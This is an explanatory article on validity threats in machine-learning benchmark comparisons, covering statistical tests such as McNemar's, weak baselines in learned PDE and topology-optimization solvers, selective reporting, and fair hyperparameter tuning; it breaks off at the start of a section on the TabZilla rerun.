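# Validity threats in machine-learning benchmarks: baselines, metrics and dataset collections

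## What a comparison of learning methods measures

Machine-learning researchers write programs that learn to make predictions from examples. To find out whether a new learning method improves on older ones, they run both on the same data and compare the scores. These benchmark comparisons are the field's main kind of evidence. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the practice to the late 1980s. After years of grand promises about translation and vision that produced few results, the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge projects on narrow problems, with shared data for building the programs and unseen data for scoring them.

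A comparison of learning methods can report accurate scores and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Researchers may have tuned the new method more carefully than its rivals, or the data may have happened to suit it. These problems are called threats to validity, and which ones matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison starts from a prediction problem, which defines the input and the required output. In the MNIST benchmark, the input is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit and the output is the digit. Researchers split a dataset of examples with known answers into training data, which the programs learn from, and test data, which is held back for scoring.

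A method is the whole procedure that turns training data into a predictor. It includes tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the size of a neural network. The procedure produces a trained model, which is a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. A baseline is a method that researchers include for comparison with the method of interest. A metric is the formula that turns predictions and true answers into a score, such as the share of digits that a trained model gets right. Researchers then rank the methods by their scores. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, current methods get about 99.87% right, which leaves little room to rank them.

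*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes concrete problems from tasks, a distinction that much of the later discussion relies on. A concrete problem is a dataset paired with a metric, so anyone can compute a score on it without further argument. A task, such as "image classification", is an abstract aim that many datasets could represent. Papers usually report results on concrete problems and describe those results as progress on a task.

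### Trained models and methods

"A is better than B" can refer to two trained models or to two learning methods. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explained the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells trains one model and ships it in the machine, so it needs to know how accurate that model is. An e-mail program's junk filter learns from each user's mail, so the company that sells the program ships the learning method and needs to know which method tends to produce good filters from training data it hasn't seen.

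Most research papers make claims of the junk-filter kind, which are harder to support. Dietterich listed four sources of random variation in these comparisons: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the method (such as a neural network's random starting values) and wrong labels in the data. A good statistical test has to allow for all four. The hardest of Dietterich's nine questions is which of two methods will do better on data from new domains.

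### From a test score to an expected error

Let $f$ be a trained model, $D_e$ a test set of inputs $x_i$ with true answers $y_i$, and $\ell$ a metric written as an error, so that lower is better. The empirical error is the average over the test set:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The expected error is the average over the whole population of cases, including all those that nobody has collected:

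$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\,Y\big)\big]$$

A comparison produces empirical errors, while its readers care about expected ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the empirical error to stand as an estimate of the expected error:

1. The test data are independent of the trained model.
2. The test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
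3. The test set is large enough for the purpose.

Independence fails most plainly when test examples also appear in the training data. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and Liao and colleagues report that performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms after deduplication. Researchers also weaken independence when they choose methods year after year by their scores on the same public test set, but the studies that Liao and colleagues collected found little or no overfitting to the test set on MNIST, on ImageNet (where researchers gathered new images to check) and in more than 100 Kaggle classification competitions. Most of this evidence concerns classification, so problems with a numerical outcome may be more vulnerable.

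Nobody can test the second condition directly. It guides data collection and limits the population to which the estimate applies. Time series usually violate it because today's value depends on yesterday's, though weaker assumptions about a stable process can sometimes replace it.

The test set size needed depends on the claim. If a trained model has a true error rate $p$ and the test set holds $n$ independent examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.3 with 10,000. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, 160 submissions predicted six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds. The best submission for school grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When the organizers resampled the test data, the winner for grades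 changed in more than half of the draws. The test set therefore gives good evidence that all the submissions predicted grades poorly, but weak evidence about which was best.

For two trained models on the same test set there is a sharper tool. McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommends for methods too costly to run more than once, ignores every example on which both models are right or both wrong. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only model A gets wrong and $c$ the number that only model B gets wrong. The statistic is

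$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two models were equally accurate, McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 less than about 5% of the time. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, A alone fails on 20 and B alone fails on 30. A's accuracy is one percentage point higher, but the statistic is (|20 − 30| − 1)²/(20 + 30) = 1.62, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

McNemar's test still concerns two trained models from a single training set. For a claim about methods the relevant quantity is an average over training sets, which Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write in essentially this form:

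$$R_A(\mathcal{D},n) = \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[R(f_{A,S})\big]$$

Here $f_{A,S}$ is the model that method A produces from a training set $S$ of $n$ examples drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The average is also over the random starting values and the randomness in tuning. Freiesleben and Zezulka state their three conditions for a trained model and then extend the inference to learning algorithms. That extension requires repeated training, because one trained model is only one sample of what its method can produce.

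Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on five deep-learning problems, changing one source of randomness at a time. Redrawing the data changed the scores most. Random starting values generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data, and tuning produced about as much as the starting values on average. Researchers usually repeat a run only with different starting values, which leaves out the largest source of variation. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements published on these problems.

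They then simulated comparisons with those amounts of noise, counting a difference as real if method A beat method B in at least three-quarters of runs. Judging by a single run of each method gave a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real differences. A test based on the probability that A beats B reduced those rates to about 5% and 30%.

### From one benchmark to a task

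A good estimate of expected error applies to only one population and one metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe broader conclusions as the result of a chain of inferences, an idea adapted from the theory of psychological testing. Generalization, described above, is the inference from the test set to new cases of the same kind. Extrapolation is the inference from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks, and conceptualization is the inference from a set of benchmarks to the task itself.

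Liao and colleagues say extrapolation requires that performance hold up across related problems and data distributions, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on others. The evidence here is mainly empirical. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it favours rankings over absolute scores. In one experiment they cite, 16 ImageNet-trained models kept almost the same order on other image-classification problems, while in other studies error rates rose sharply after small changes to the data. This is encouraging for comparing methods, since "A beats B" is a claim about order. But they also cite a study of chest X-rays in which models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays. The ranking seems to carry over among ordinary photographs, but not necessarily to other kinds of images.

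Liao and colleagues distinguish two questions about whether results transfer between problems. The first is whether a particular method's lead over particular baselines reappears on another problem. The second, broader question is whether progress across all methods on one problem goes along with progress on another. A benchmark may do well on the broader test and still mislead readers about the two methods that a given paper compares.

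Judging a benchmark's conceptualization depends more on argument than on further runs. The prediction problem has to capture what matters in the task, the data have to represent its classes, and the metric has to reflect success at it. ImageNet's contest metric is questionable on the last point. It counted an answer as correct if the true label was among five guesses, because about 20% of the images have several plausible labels while the dataset records only one. But this rule also rewards some poor answers. A model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks.

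A conclusion about the task needs every link. Good evidence for extrapolation cannot repair a test set that leaked into the training data.

### Types of validity threat

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes validity threats as assumptions, often hidden and sometimes untestable, that can invalidate a research claim if they are false. It uses four types of validity from the social sciences. It covers experiments on very large models that researchers can afford to train only once, so the table below adapts the types to comparisons of methods. The failures in the last column come from Liao and colleagues.

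| Type | Question | Most exposed part | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Would the gap survive new data and new runs? | Sampling noise | A small test set puts the worse method ahead by chance |
| Internal | Did the method itself cause the gap? | Baselines and their tuning | In metric learning, newer methods owed most of their apparent gains to better underlying networks and unequal tuning budgets |
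| External | Does the gap hold elsewhere? | Datasets | Models for diagnosing pneumonia may not carry over to hospitals with different equipment and patients |
| Construct | Does the score measure what the claim is about? | Metric, and what the data represent | Human judges sometimes rank translation systems in a different order from BLEU, an automatic score |

Internal validity is the easiest to misjudge, because an experiment that looks fair can change two things at once. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for training programs by reward, succeeded an older method called TRPO. Its code also included several refinements that had little to do with its central idea. Liao and colleagues describe research in which TRPO with those refinements beat PPO without them, and adding the refinements helped more than switching methods. PPO still led when both methods had the refinements or neither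 did, so it was the better method, but most of the improvement originally credited to its central idea came from the refinements.

The types of validity overlap. Some X-ray models that appeared to recognize collapsed lungs had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. One can call this a failure of construct validity, because the score measured drain detection, or of external validity, because the models did badly on new patients without drains. The label matters less than the remedy, which here is to score the models on images without drains.

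Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticize evaluation practice, from fields as far apart as recommender systems and machine translation, and sorted the failures into two categories. Their internal validity category covers differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overfitting through reuse of the test set, and inadequate baselines. Their external validity category covers metrics and datasets that fit the task badly, and careless comparisons to human performance. The internal category includes small test sets, which the table classes as a statistical threat, and the external category includes poorly chosen metrics, which the table classes as a construct threat. The review shows that these failures recur across fields, but not how often they occur, because it consists of papers written by people looking for problems.

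They also drew a random sample of papers from four large conferences between 2016 and 2021. The 103 that used benchmarks averaged 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics, and more than 65% relied on three datasets or fewer, which is weak evidence for any claim about a task.

### Writing the claim down

The procedure that Freiesleben and Zezulka take over from educational testing begins with the intended conclusion. The researcher states it, lists the conditions under which the scores would support it, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to fit. "Method A is better than method B" is too vague to start from. A usable version might read:

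> Method A predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days with an expected error rate at least one percentage point lower than method B's and logistic regression's. This holds on each of twelve named datasets, with 10,000 training records per dataset and 100 tuning trials per method.

In symbols, for every dataset $j$ and every rival $B$:

$$R_B(\mathcal{D}_j,n,T) - R_A(\mathcal{D}_j,n,T) \ge m$$

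with $n = 10{,}000$ records, $T = 100$ trials and a margin $m$ of 0.01. The sentence names the problems, the metric, the tuning budget and the rivals, and a change in any of them could reverse the result. Logistic regression, a simple linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, is there so that the claim does not rest on a single opponent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives similar advice for trials of AI assistance: avoid "AI causes improvement in X" unless the claim specifies the treatment, the quantity estimated and the study period.

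The claim also needs a rule for uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied one to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems for AI agents. Two of the top entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a gap of two problems. Huang counted a lead as supported only if its 95% interval excluded zero and the estimated gap was at least two percentage points. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten, 5 had a stable winner, 1 had a result that depended on how much weight each code repository received, and 39 did not meet the rule. With intervals wide enough to cover all 45 pairs at once, no pair had a supported winner. Even this rule is less strict than the hospital claim requires. That claim says the true gap is at least one point, so the lower end of the interval would have to be at least one point.

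Each of Huang's entries is also a whole configuration, made up of a language model and its tools, prompts and stopping rule. A lead on the leaderboard may come from any part of that configuration. Attributing it to the language model alone would require runs that pair several models with several sets of tools.

The order of work matters because a researcher who writes the claim last, with several metrics and a dozen datasets available, can pick the combination on which the favoured method won. Narrowing a claim after seeing the results is sound practice, and the final step of the procedure calls for it. But switching to a different claim that the same results happen to support requires a fresh test.

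Each broader version of the hospital claim requires additional evidence. To generalize from the named datasets to hospital records, the researcher has to show that the twelve are a reasonable sample of such records. Calling method A "more accurate" without naming a metric requires scores on the other metrics that hospitals care about, and calling it "the best available method" requires a comparison with every serious rival, each properly tuned. If the paper credits the lead to a new component of method A, the researcher has to run A without that component on the same datasets and with the same 100 trials.

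## Choosing the methods to compare against

The hospital claim above compares method A with method B and logistic regression. A reader judging this claim will ask why the researcher chose those two baselines and whether the researcher left out a stronger one.

The choice of baselines biases the result in one direction. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of baselines and $R_B$ the expected error of each. The lead of method A is its distance from the best of them:

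$$L(\mathcal{B}) = \min_{B\in\mathcal{B}} R_B - R_A$$

Adding a baseline can lower the minimum but can't raise it. Omitting a baseline can therefore only make method A look better. A long list of baselines doesn't prevent this, since ten weak baselines are no harder to beat than the best of the ten.

### Kinds of baseline

Five kinds of baseline are in common use, and each answers a different question.

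| Baseline | Question it answers | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor, which ignores the inputs | Has the method learned anything useful? | The winner may be worse than a constant guess |
| Simple model, such as logistic regression | Does the problem need a complex method? | A much cheaper method may do as well |
| Established non-learning technique | Is machine learning worth using here? | The method may lead only among learning methods |
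| Best tuned member of each model family | Is this the best available approach? | The whole family may suit the data badly |
| New method without its new component | Did the new idea cause the gain? | The gain may come from tuning or engineering |

Suppose 12% of patients return to hospital within 30 days. A trivial predictor that predicts "no return" for everyone has an error rate of 12%. If method A has an error rate of 13% and method B 15%, A does better than B, but each has a higher error rate than the trivial predictor.

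Recommender systems are programs that suggest items such as products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reran a neural recommender called CMN on data from Epinions, a product-review site. The test held back one item per user and checked whether the recommender placed it in its top five. Recommending the most popular items to everybody succeeded for 54% of users, CMN for 42%, and four simple personalized baselines for 35% to 38%. CMN looked like a clear winner when compared only with the personalized baselines, and the paper that introduced it had not included the popularity baseline.

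On the other two datasets in the same rerun, at least two of the simple personalized methods beat CMN on every metric. Some of these simple methods just recommend items that similar users chose. Simple baselines are also central to a dispute about predicting the effects of gene changes, which a later section covers.

The established non-learning technique is whatever people would use without machine learning, such as a numerical solver in engineering or a checklist score on a hospital ward. Specialists may have spent decades improving it, and people who build learning methods often don't know which version is good.

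To call a method the best available, a researcher needs to compare it with at least one well-tuned member of every model family that plausibly suits the data. Many papers compare a new neural network only with earlier neural networks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point out that this lets weak baselines spread from paper to paper. If none of the earlier networks beat a good linear method, a new network can outperform them all and still be worse than the linear method.

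Hospital records come as tables, so a set of methods from several families would include a linear method, boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and a neural network. A fourth neural network would probably add less to the comparison than the first boosted-tree method, because methods built on the same principle tend to do badly on the same data. The researcher should choose each family's entry by its score on validation data, a part of the training data kept aside for such choices. Choosing by test score would favour entries that did well on the test set by chance. The families also need comparable tuning, which the next section covers.

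Ablation means removing the new component from a method and running the rest. The PPO case above shows why it matters. But a component that improves a weak system may do nothing for a strong one. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, tested this for document search by adding five neural ranking models, one at a time, to a well-tuned conventional search method. Four gave no statistically significant improvement. The fifth raised average precision, a score that rewards putting relevant documents near the top, from 0.303 to 0.315. An ablation is therefore more convincing when the system without the new component is already competitive.

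### The review of machine learning for fluid equations

Some of the clearest evidence on weak baselines comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. A numerical solver approximates the solution on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. Researchers train neural networks to replace all or part of the solver, hoping to get similar answers faster.

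McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how fairly such papers had measured their speed. They read through the titles from 2016 onwards on the Google Scholar profiles of researchers they knew in the field, then went through every article that cited either of two key papers. This gave them 358 candidates. A paper qualified if it used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed such as grid resolution, with that of a standard numerical solver.

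The review left out physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn a solution by penalizing violations of the equation, because specialists already knew that they are slower than standard solvers. Of the 82 papers that qualified, 76 claimed that their method beat the standard solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 positive papers by two rules:

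- **Equal accuracy:** compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- **Efficient solver:** compare with a numerical solver that is efficient for that equation.

Researchers usually broke the equal-accuracy rule by timing a less accurate network against the very accurate solver that had produced the training data. A numerical solver can also run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so this kind of comparison could show a large speedup even between two runs of the same solver.

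Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. In 25 of them the numerical solver was inefficient, and the other 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule. Of the remaining papers, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The reviewers passed papers when they were unsure, so 60 is a conservative count by their own standards. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains, which is a reason to be wary of headline speedups in the thousands.

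### Matching accuracy: a worked example

Suppose a numerical solver simulates a two-dimensional flow on a grid of 256 × 256 points in 512 seconds. Doubling the resolution along each side quadruples the number of points. The solver must also halve its time step to stay stable, which doubles the number of steps. Each doubling therefore multiplies the runtime by 2³ = 8, so runtime grows with the cube of the resolution. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, derive the same scaling for a solver of this type, apart from a logarithmic factor.

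A fair comparison uses a numerical solver that is as accurate as the learned one. One learned solver produces its answer in 1.7 seconds, and its developer reports a 300-fold speedup over a numerical solver that takes 512 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid. The numerical solver is equally accurate on a 32 × 32 grid, which is 8 times coarser along each side and reduces its runtime to 512/8³ = 1 second. At equal accuracy, the learned solver therefore takes 1.7 times as long as the numerical solver.

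More generally, let $S$ be the reported speedup, $r$ the factor by which the grid can be coarser at matched accuracy, and $p$ the power with which cost grows. Then

$$S_{\text{fair}} = \frac{S}{r^{\,p}}$$

Here the learned solver's speedup is 300/512, or about 0.59, so it is slower than the numerical solver. If the matching grid were only 4 times coarser, the learned solver would be 300/64 ≈ 4.7 times faster. The two are equally fast at $r$ ≈ 6.7, the cube root of 300. The researcher therefore has to run the numerical solver on coarser grids and measure the error each time rather than judge it by eye, because a coarser solution often looks much the same.

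Even a learned solver with a real speedup saves time overall only after it makes up for the time spent generating its training data. In the 4-times-coarser case, the numerical solver takes 8 seconds per problem, and the learned one saves 6.3 of them. If its developer made 1,000 training examples with the fine-grid solver, generating them took 512,000 seconds. The learned solver has to solve about 81,000 problems to recover that time, and more to recover the time spent on training.

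McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting this break-even number, among other things. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for a learned solver of flow through porous material, trained on 1,000 examples. It was about 30,000 queries on a 64 × 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid.

### Ten reruns with stronger baselines

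McGreivy and Hakim used stronger numerical solvers to rerun the comparisons in ten of the papers. In nine cases the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the numerical solver in the paper, and in seven it beat the learned solver.

The Fourier neural operator, a widely cited learned solver, was one of the three that kept a lead. Its developers had reported speedups of up to 1,000 times over traditional solvers. In the rerun it was 7 times faster, with the network on a graphics processor and the numerical solver on a laptop's ordinary processor. Huang and colleagues found that in a showcase application from the original paper, a 440-fold speedup per query fell to about 1.5-fold once they counted the whole job.

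One of the seven reversals involved a partly learned flow solver by Kochkov and colleagues, with a reported speedup of 40 to 80 times. It turned out to be slightly slower than a solver suited to smooth flows in a repeating domain. The developers had reached a similar conclusion in their own later work, so this reversal does not depend only on the reviewers' coding skill.

The reviewers chose mostly well-known papers on one- or two-dimensional problems with simple geometries, where very efficient numerical solvers are available, so the seven reversals don't mean that 70% of the field's wins are false. Learned solvers may do better on irregular three-dimensional shapes.

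### Selective reporting of wins

A field's papers can also mislead because researchers don't report unfavorable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 positive papers with 60 papers on PINNs. Of the positive papers, 61 (80%) mentioned speed or use of computation relative to standard solvers in the abstract. Only 5 (8%) of the PINN papers did, and McGreivy and Hakim assume that those researchers knew their method was slower.

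That contrast overstates the difference, because papers needed a speed comparison to get into the positive group but not the PINN group. Of the 60 PINN papers, 7 reported relative speed anywhere, and 5 of those 7 put it in the abstract, which is not far from the positive group's rate. It is more telling that so few reported speed at all, since all 60 teams had generated their reference solutions with a standard solver and could easily have timed it. Some may have left speed out because their paper was about something else, but the omission is strange in papers about solving equations, many of which aimed to make PINNs faster.

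More direct evidence comes from three of the positive papers. They compared their method with a stronger solver in the body or appendix, but with a weaker one in the abstract. Someone who read only the abstract would get the wrong impression from an otherwise complete paper. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 232 abstracts that reported results. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results.

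### Limits, replies and later work

The 79% covers papers from 2016 to April 2023, when the search ended, and only those on fluid-related equations. The reviewers left out weather, turbulence models and solid mechanics, and may have missed papers with few citations. Two people judged which solvers were efficient, though they e-mailed every paper's authors for corrections. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed, six disagreed and two supplied information. The reviewers changed six of their verdicts or descriptions and one of the reruns.

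Johannes Brandstetter, first author of one of the ten rerun papers, responded in the same journal with *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He accepted that fair comparison is a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, carried the question into a field that the review had excluded. Topology optimization decides where to put material so that a structure is, for example, as stiff as possible. They tested OAT, a neural network that generates designs, and made the conventional rival fairer step by step:

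| Comparison on a 256 × 256 grid | OAT's speedup |
|---|---|
| Published times | 134× |
| Both released programs on one workstation | 78.6× |
| Efficient version of the same conventional algorithm | 18.6× |
| The efficient version, timed only until its design matches OAT's | 3.47× |

Better code for the same algorithm cut the speedup by a factor of about four, and counting the conventional program's time only until its design matched OAT's cut it by another factor of about five. The final speedup is the median of five problems, and in two of them the conventional program never matched OAT's design within its 150 iterations. Yang and Wang found the matching points after the runs, which favours the conventional program, because a real user wouldn't know when to stop. Even so, OAT was faster, though by much less than the published times imply.

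A second learned method, HGTO, lost its entire speed advantage. It ran up to 10.8 times faster than its authors' own conventional code but slower than an efficient version on all six problems at matched quality. Of six further methods, two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one lost it and two could not be compared fairly. One of the two that kept their full advantage, a network that produces a design in a single step, was still more than 10,000 times faster than the conventional algorithm it was compared with. But that algorithm came from the original paper and needed over 4,600 structural analyses per run, and Yang and Wang did not test a better one.

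Yang and Wang also examined 28 published speed claims. They used two language models to assess the claims and a third to settle disagreements. This method flagged 8 claims as lacking evidence of equal design quality. Yang and Wang counted 11 when they read the claims themselves. Both shares (29% and 39%) are well below 79%, but they cover only one type of failure and come from a small sample.

Learned methods sometimes keep their lead over strong baselines. Huang and Stuart compared learned solvers with well-chosen numerical ones on three problems: flow through porous material, a two-dimensional fluid flow and the air pressure on a car's surface. The comparison favoured the learned solvers by leaving out the computation needed for training. When a rough answer was enough, the learned solvers were faster on all three problems, by a factor of about ten on the fluid flow. For high accuracy,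 the numerical solvers did better on all three. On porous flow, the learned solver's error stopped falling at around 0.5%, even with more data or a larger network. A claim that learned solvers are faster should therefore state the accuracy at which this holds.

### Earlier findings in document search and recommendation

Researchers in document search had noticed the problem more than a decade before. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short companion to their better-known *Improvements that don't add up* (both 2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated results from 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008. The papers used shared test collections from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. Many claimed significant improvements over their baselines, but scores did not rise overall in those ten years. On one collection, a free search program called Terrier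 scored higher than all but four of the results published since its 2005 release.

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, found weak baselines in two new papers on neural search. Lin tuned an older method that matches words and then expands the query with terms from the top results. It equalled the best average precision in one paper (0.297) and beat the best in the other by 0.299 to 0.272. Lin had picked the two papers as examples, so they couldn't show how common weak baselines were. Yang and colleagues, including Lin, then collected 109 papers that had used the same test collection from 2004. A third of them had a baseline below the median entry in the original evaluation, and only six had beaten its best entry.

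Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to rerun 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and reproduced seven. Simple methods often beat six of those, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural methods.

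Neural search soon improved. Lin withdrew the criticism in December 2019, writing in *The neural hype, justified!*, "What a difference a year makes!" The change came with language models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained to rank documents. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) cites 2019 announcements in which Google said it was applying BERT to search ranking and Microsoft credited similar models with Bing's largest quality gains of the past year. The weak baselines had shown only that the evidence for neural search was poor, not that neural search could not work.

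According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), researchers who reproduce a recommender method now typically rebuild its core and then add more baselines. But *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) describes popular evaluation toolkits that give significantly different results for the same method with matching settings, even for a simple baseline. Default choices sometimes change scores by more than the gains papers claim.

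### Justifying the list when the strongest rival is unknown

On a well-kept leaderboard the strongest rival is easy to find. Elsewhere there may be no agreed answer. McGreivy and Hakim say that even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which numerical solver will be fastest on a given equation. A researcher in that position can't prove that the list is complete, but can show how they put it together. The advice in these studies adds up to a workable procedure:

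1. Before running the new method, list the model families and non-learning techniques that might do well. Ask people who work on the task itself, since they may use something that never appears in machine-learning papers.
2. Look up the best published scores on the same data and include them, whichever family they come from. Lin describes how language-processing researchers copy the results table from the previous best paper and add their own row.
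3. Try several candidates from each family on validation data and keep the best. For equations, McGreivy and Hakim recommend testing several numerical solvers and using the most efficient.
4. Choose a well-maintained implementation of each baseline and name it. Search researchers have catalogued at least half a dozen variants of methods that share a name, so "we compared with BM25", a standard word-matching method, doesn't identify a baseline.
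5. State which candidates did not make the list, and why. If the researcher isn't sure that the strongest baseline is strong enough, the paper should say so.

Published scores also help to catch mistakes. If a baseline scores well below its published result under the same conditions, the researcher has probably run it badly. For speed claims, Yang and Wang ask researchers to report at least the conventional code, the hardware, the quality of the result, what each timing includes and the resources used for data and training.

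A fair test of whether a paper chose its baselines well considers only methods that were available at the time. Yang and Wang checked that every part of their efficient code predated the learned methods whose results it changed, so the original authors could in principle have used it. Someone choosing a method today should include newer methods in the comparison too.

The conclusion should then name the list. For the hospital example it might read:

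> Method A had a lower error rate than logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network and the hospital's own risk score. The first three were the best of eleven candidates on validation data. The comparison leaves out one commercial system, whose owner does not allow testing.

The claim "Method A is the state of the art" would also need evidence about the commercial system. With the narrower wording, a reader who knows of a twelfth method can run it on the same data and check whether Method A still performs best.

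## Tuning and running every method on equal terms

A well-chosen baseline can still lose unfairly if the researcher gives it poor settings, too little computing time or faulty code. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe one version of this, "baseline nerfing", in which researchers pick a competitive baseline but tune it less than the new method. They consider it a practice that can plausibly happen by accident. For example, a researcher who has spent months on a new method knows which settings suit it, but may spend only an afternoon tuning the boosted trees it is compared with.

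### Settings, validation and search

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher fixes before training, unlike the values a method learns from the data. For boosted trees, they include the maximum depth of each tree and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones. For a neural network, they include the learning rate, the number of layers and the width of each layer. The best values differ between datasets, so the researcher tries many combinations, each called a trial, and keeps the one with the lowest error.

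Researchers choose settings, like baselines, using validation data. In hold-out validation, the researcher sets aside one fixed part of the training data, trains the method with each candidate setting on the rest, and compares the errors on the part set aside. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the training data into five equal parts and trains the method five times with each candidate setting, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error on it. The candidate's score is the average of the five errors. This takes about five times as much computing as hold-out validation, but it uses every training example once for validation.

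The extra examples matter because researchers choose settings by comparing noisy error estimates. For example, if a setting has a true error rate of 10%, its measured error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points on a hold-out part of 100 of the 500 training records, and about 1.3 points on all 500. If a researcher compares 100 settings of similar quality on the hold-out part, chance will mostly determine which one scores best.

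The other question is how many settings to try. In random search, the researcher draws each combination at random from a chosen range. The probability that at least one of $n$ trials lands among the best 5% of settings in that range is

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.95^n$$

That gives 40% for 10 trials, 79% for 30 and 99% for 100. The formula doesn't cover settings outside the range, and finding a good setting doesn't help if a worse one then scores higher because validation is noisy. The formula also ignores how sensitive each method is to its settings. The best 5% of settings may be hardly better than the average for a robust method, while a sensitive method may work well only in a small part of its range.

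A method can beat an equally good one just because it got more tuning trials. If two copies of the same method get 10 and 100 random trials, each of the 110 settings is equally likely to be the best, so the second copy wins with probability 100/110, or 91%. The size of the winner's lead depends on how sensitive the method is to its settings.

### What "equal" should mean

Leech and colleagues say that researchers have to optimize the baselines and their own method by a "similar amount", and admit that this is hard to define. The phrase has at least five possible definitions.

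| Meaning of "equal" | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of trials | Easy to count and independent of hardware | A trial may take seconds for one method and hours for another |
| Same computing time | Matches the position of a user with a fixed budget | Penalizes slow code, and may stop a method far short of its best |
| Same human effort | Covers debugging and the choice of search ranges, which trial counts miss | Nobody can measure it well |
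| Default settings for all | Shows what a user who doesn't tune will get | Rewards methods whose defaults happen to suit the datasets |
| Tuning until nothing improves | Compares each method near its best | Expensive, and one method may need far more trials |

The right tuning budget depends on the claim. If the claim is that method A is the most accurate, every method should get the same number of trials or be tuned until it stops improving. If the claim is about what a hospital can achieve with one computer over a weekend, equal computing time is the better rule. A researcher who uses equal trials should still report computing time, since a small lead may not be worth fifty times the computation.

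Human effort can favor one method even when every method gets the same number of trials. The person who sets the search ranges chooses better ones for a familiar method. If the researcher also developed method A on the same twelve hospital datasets, the months of development amount to many uncounted trials.

Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on the tuning budget by recording each method's best setting so far, by validation error, after 10, 30 and 100 trials, and reporting the test scores of all three. This requires little extra training. If two methods swap places between 30 and 100 trials, the conclusion about which is better holds only for a stated budget.

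### The rerun of the TabZilla benchmark

McElfresh and colleagues published TabZilla, a benchmark for tabular data, in 2023 to find out when neural networks beat boosted trees. They ran up to 30 trials per method on 196 datasets, with hold-out validation and tight time limits, then selected 36 hard datasets as a benchmark for others to use.

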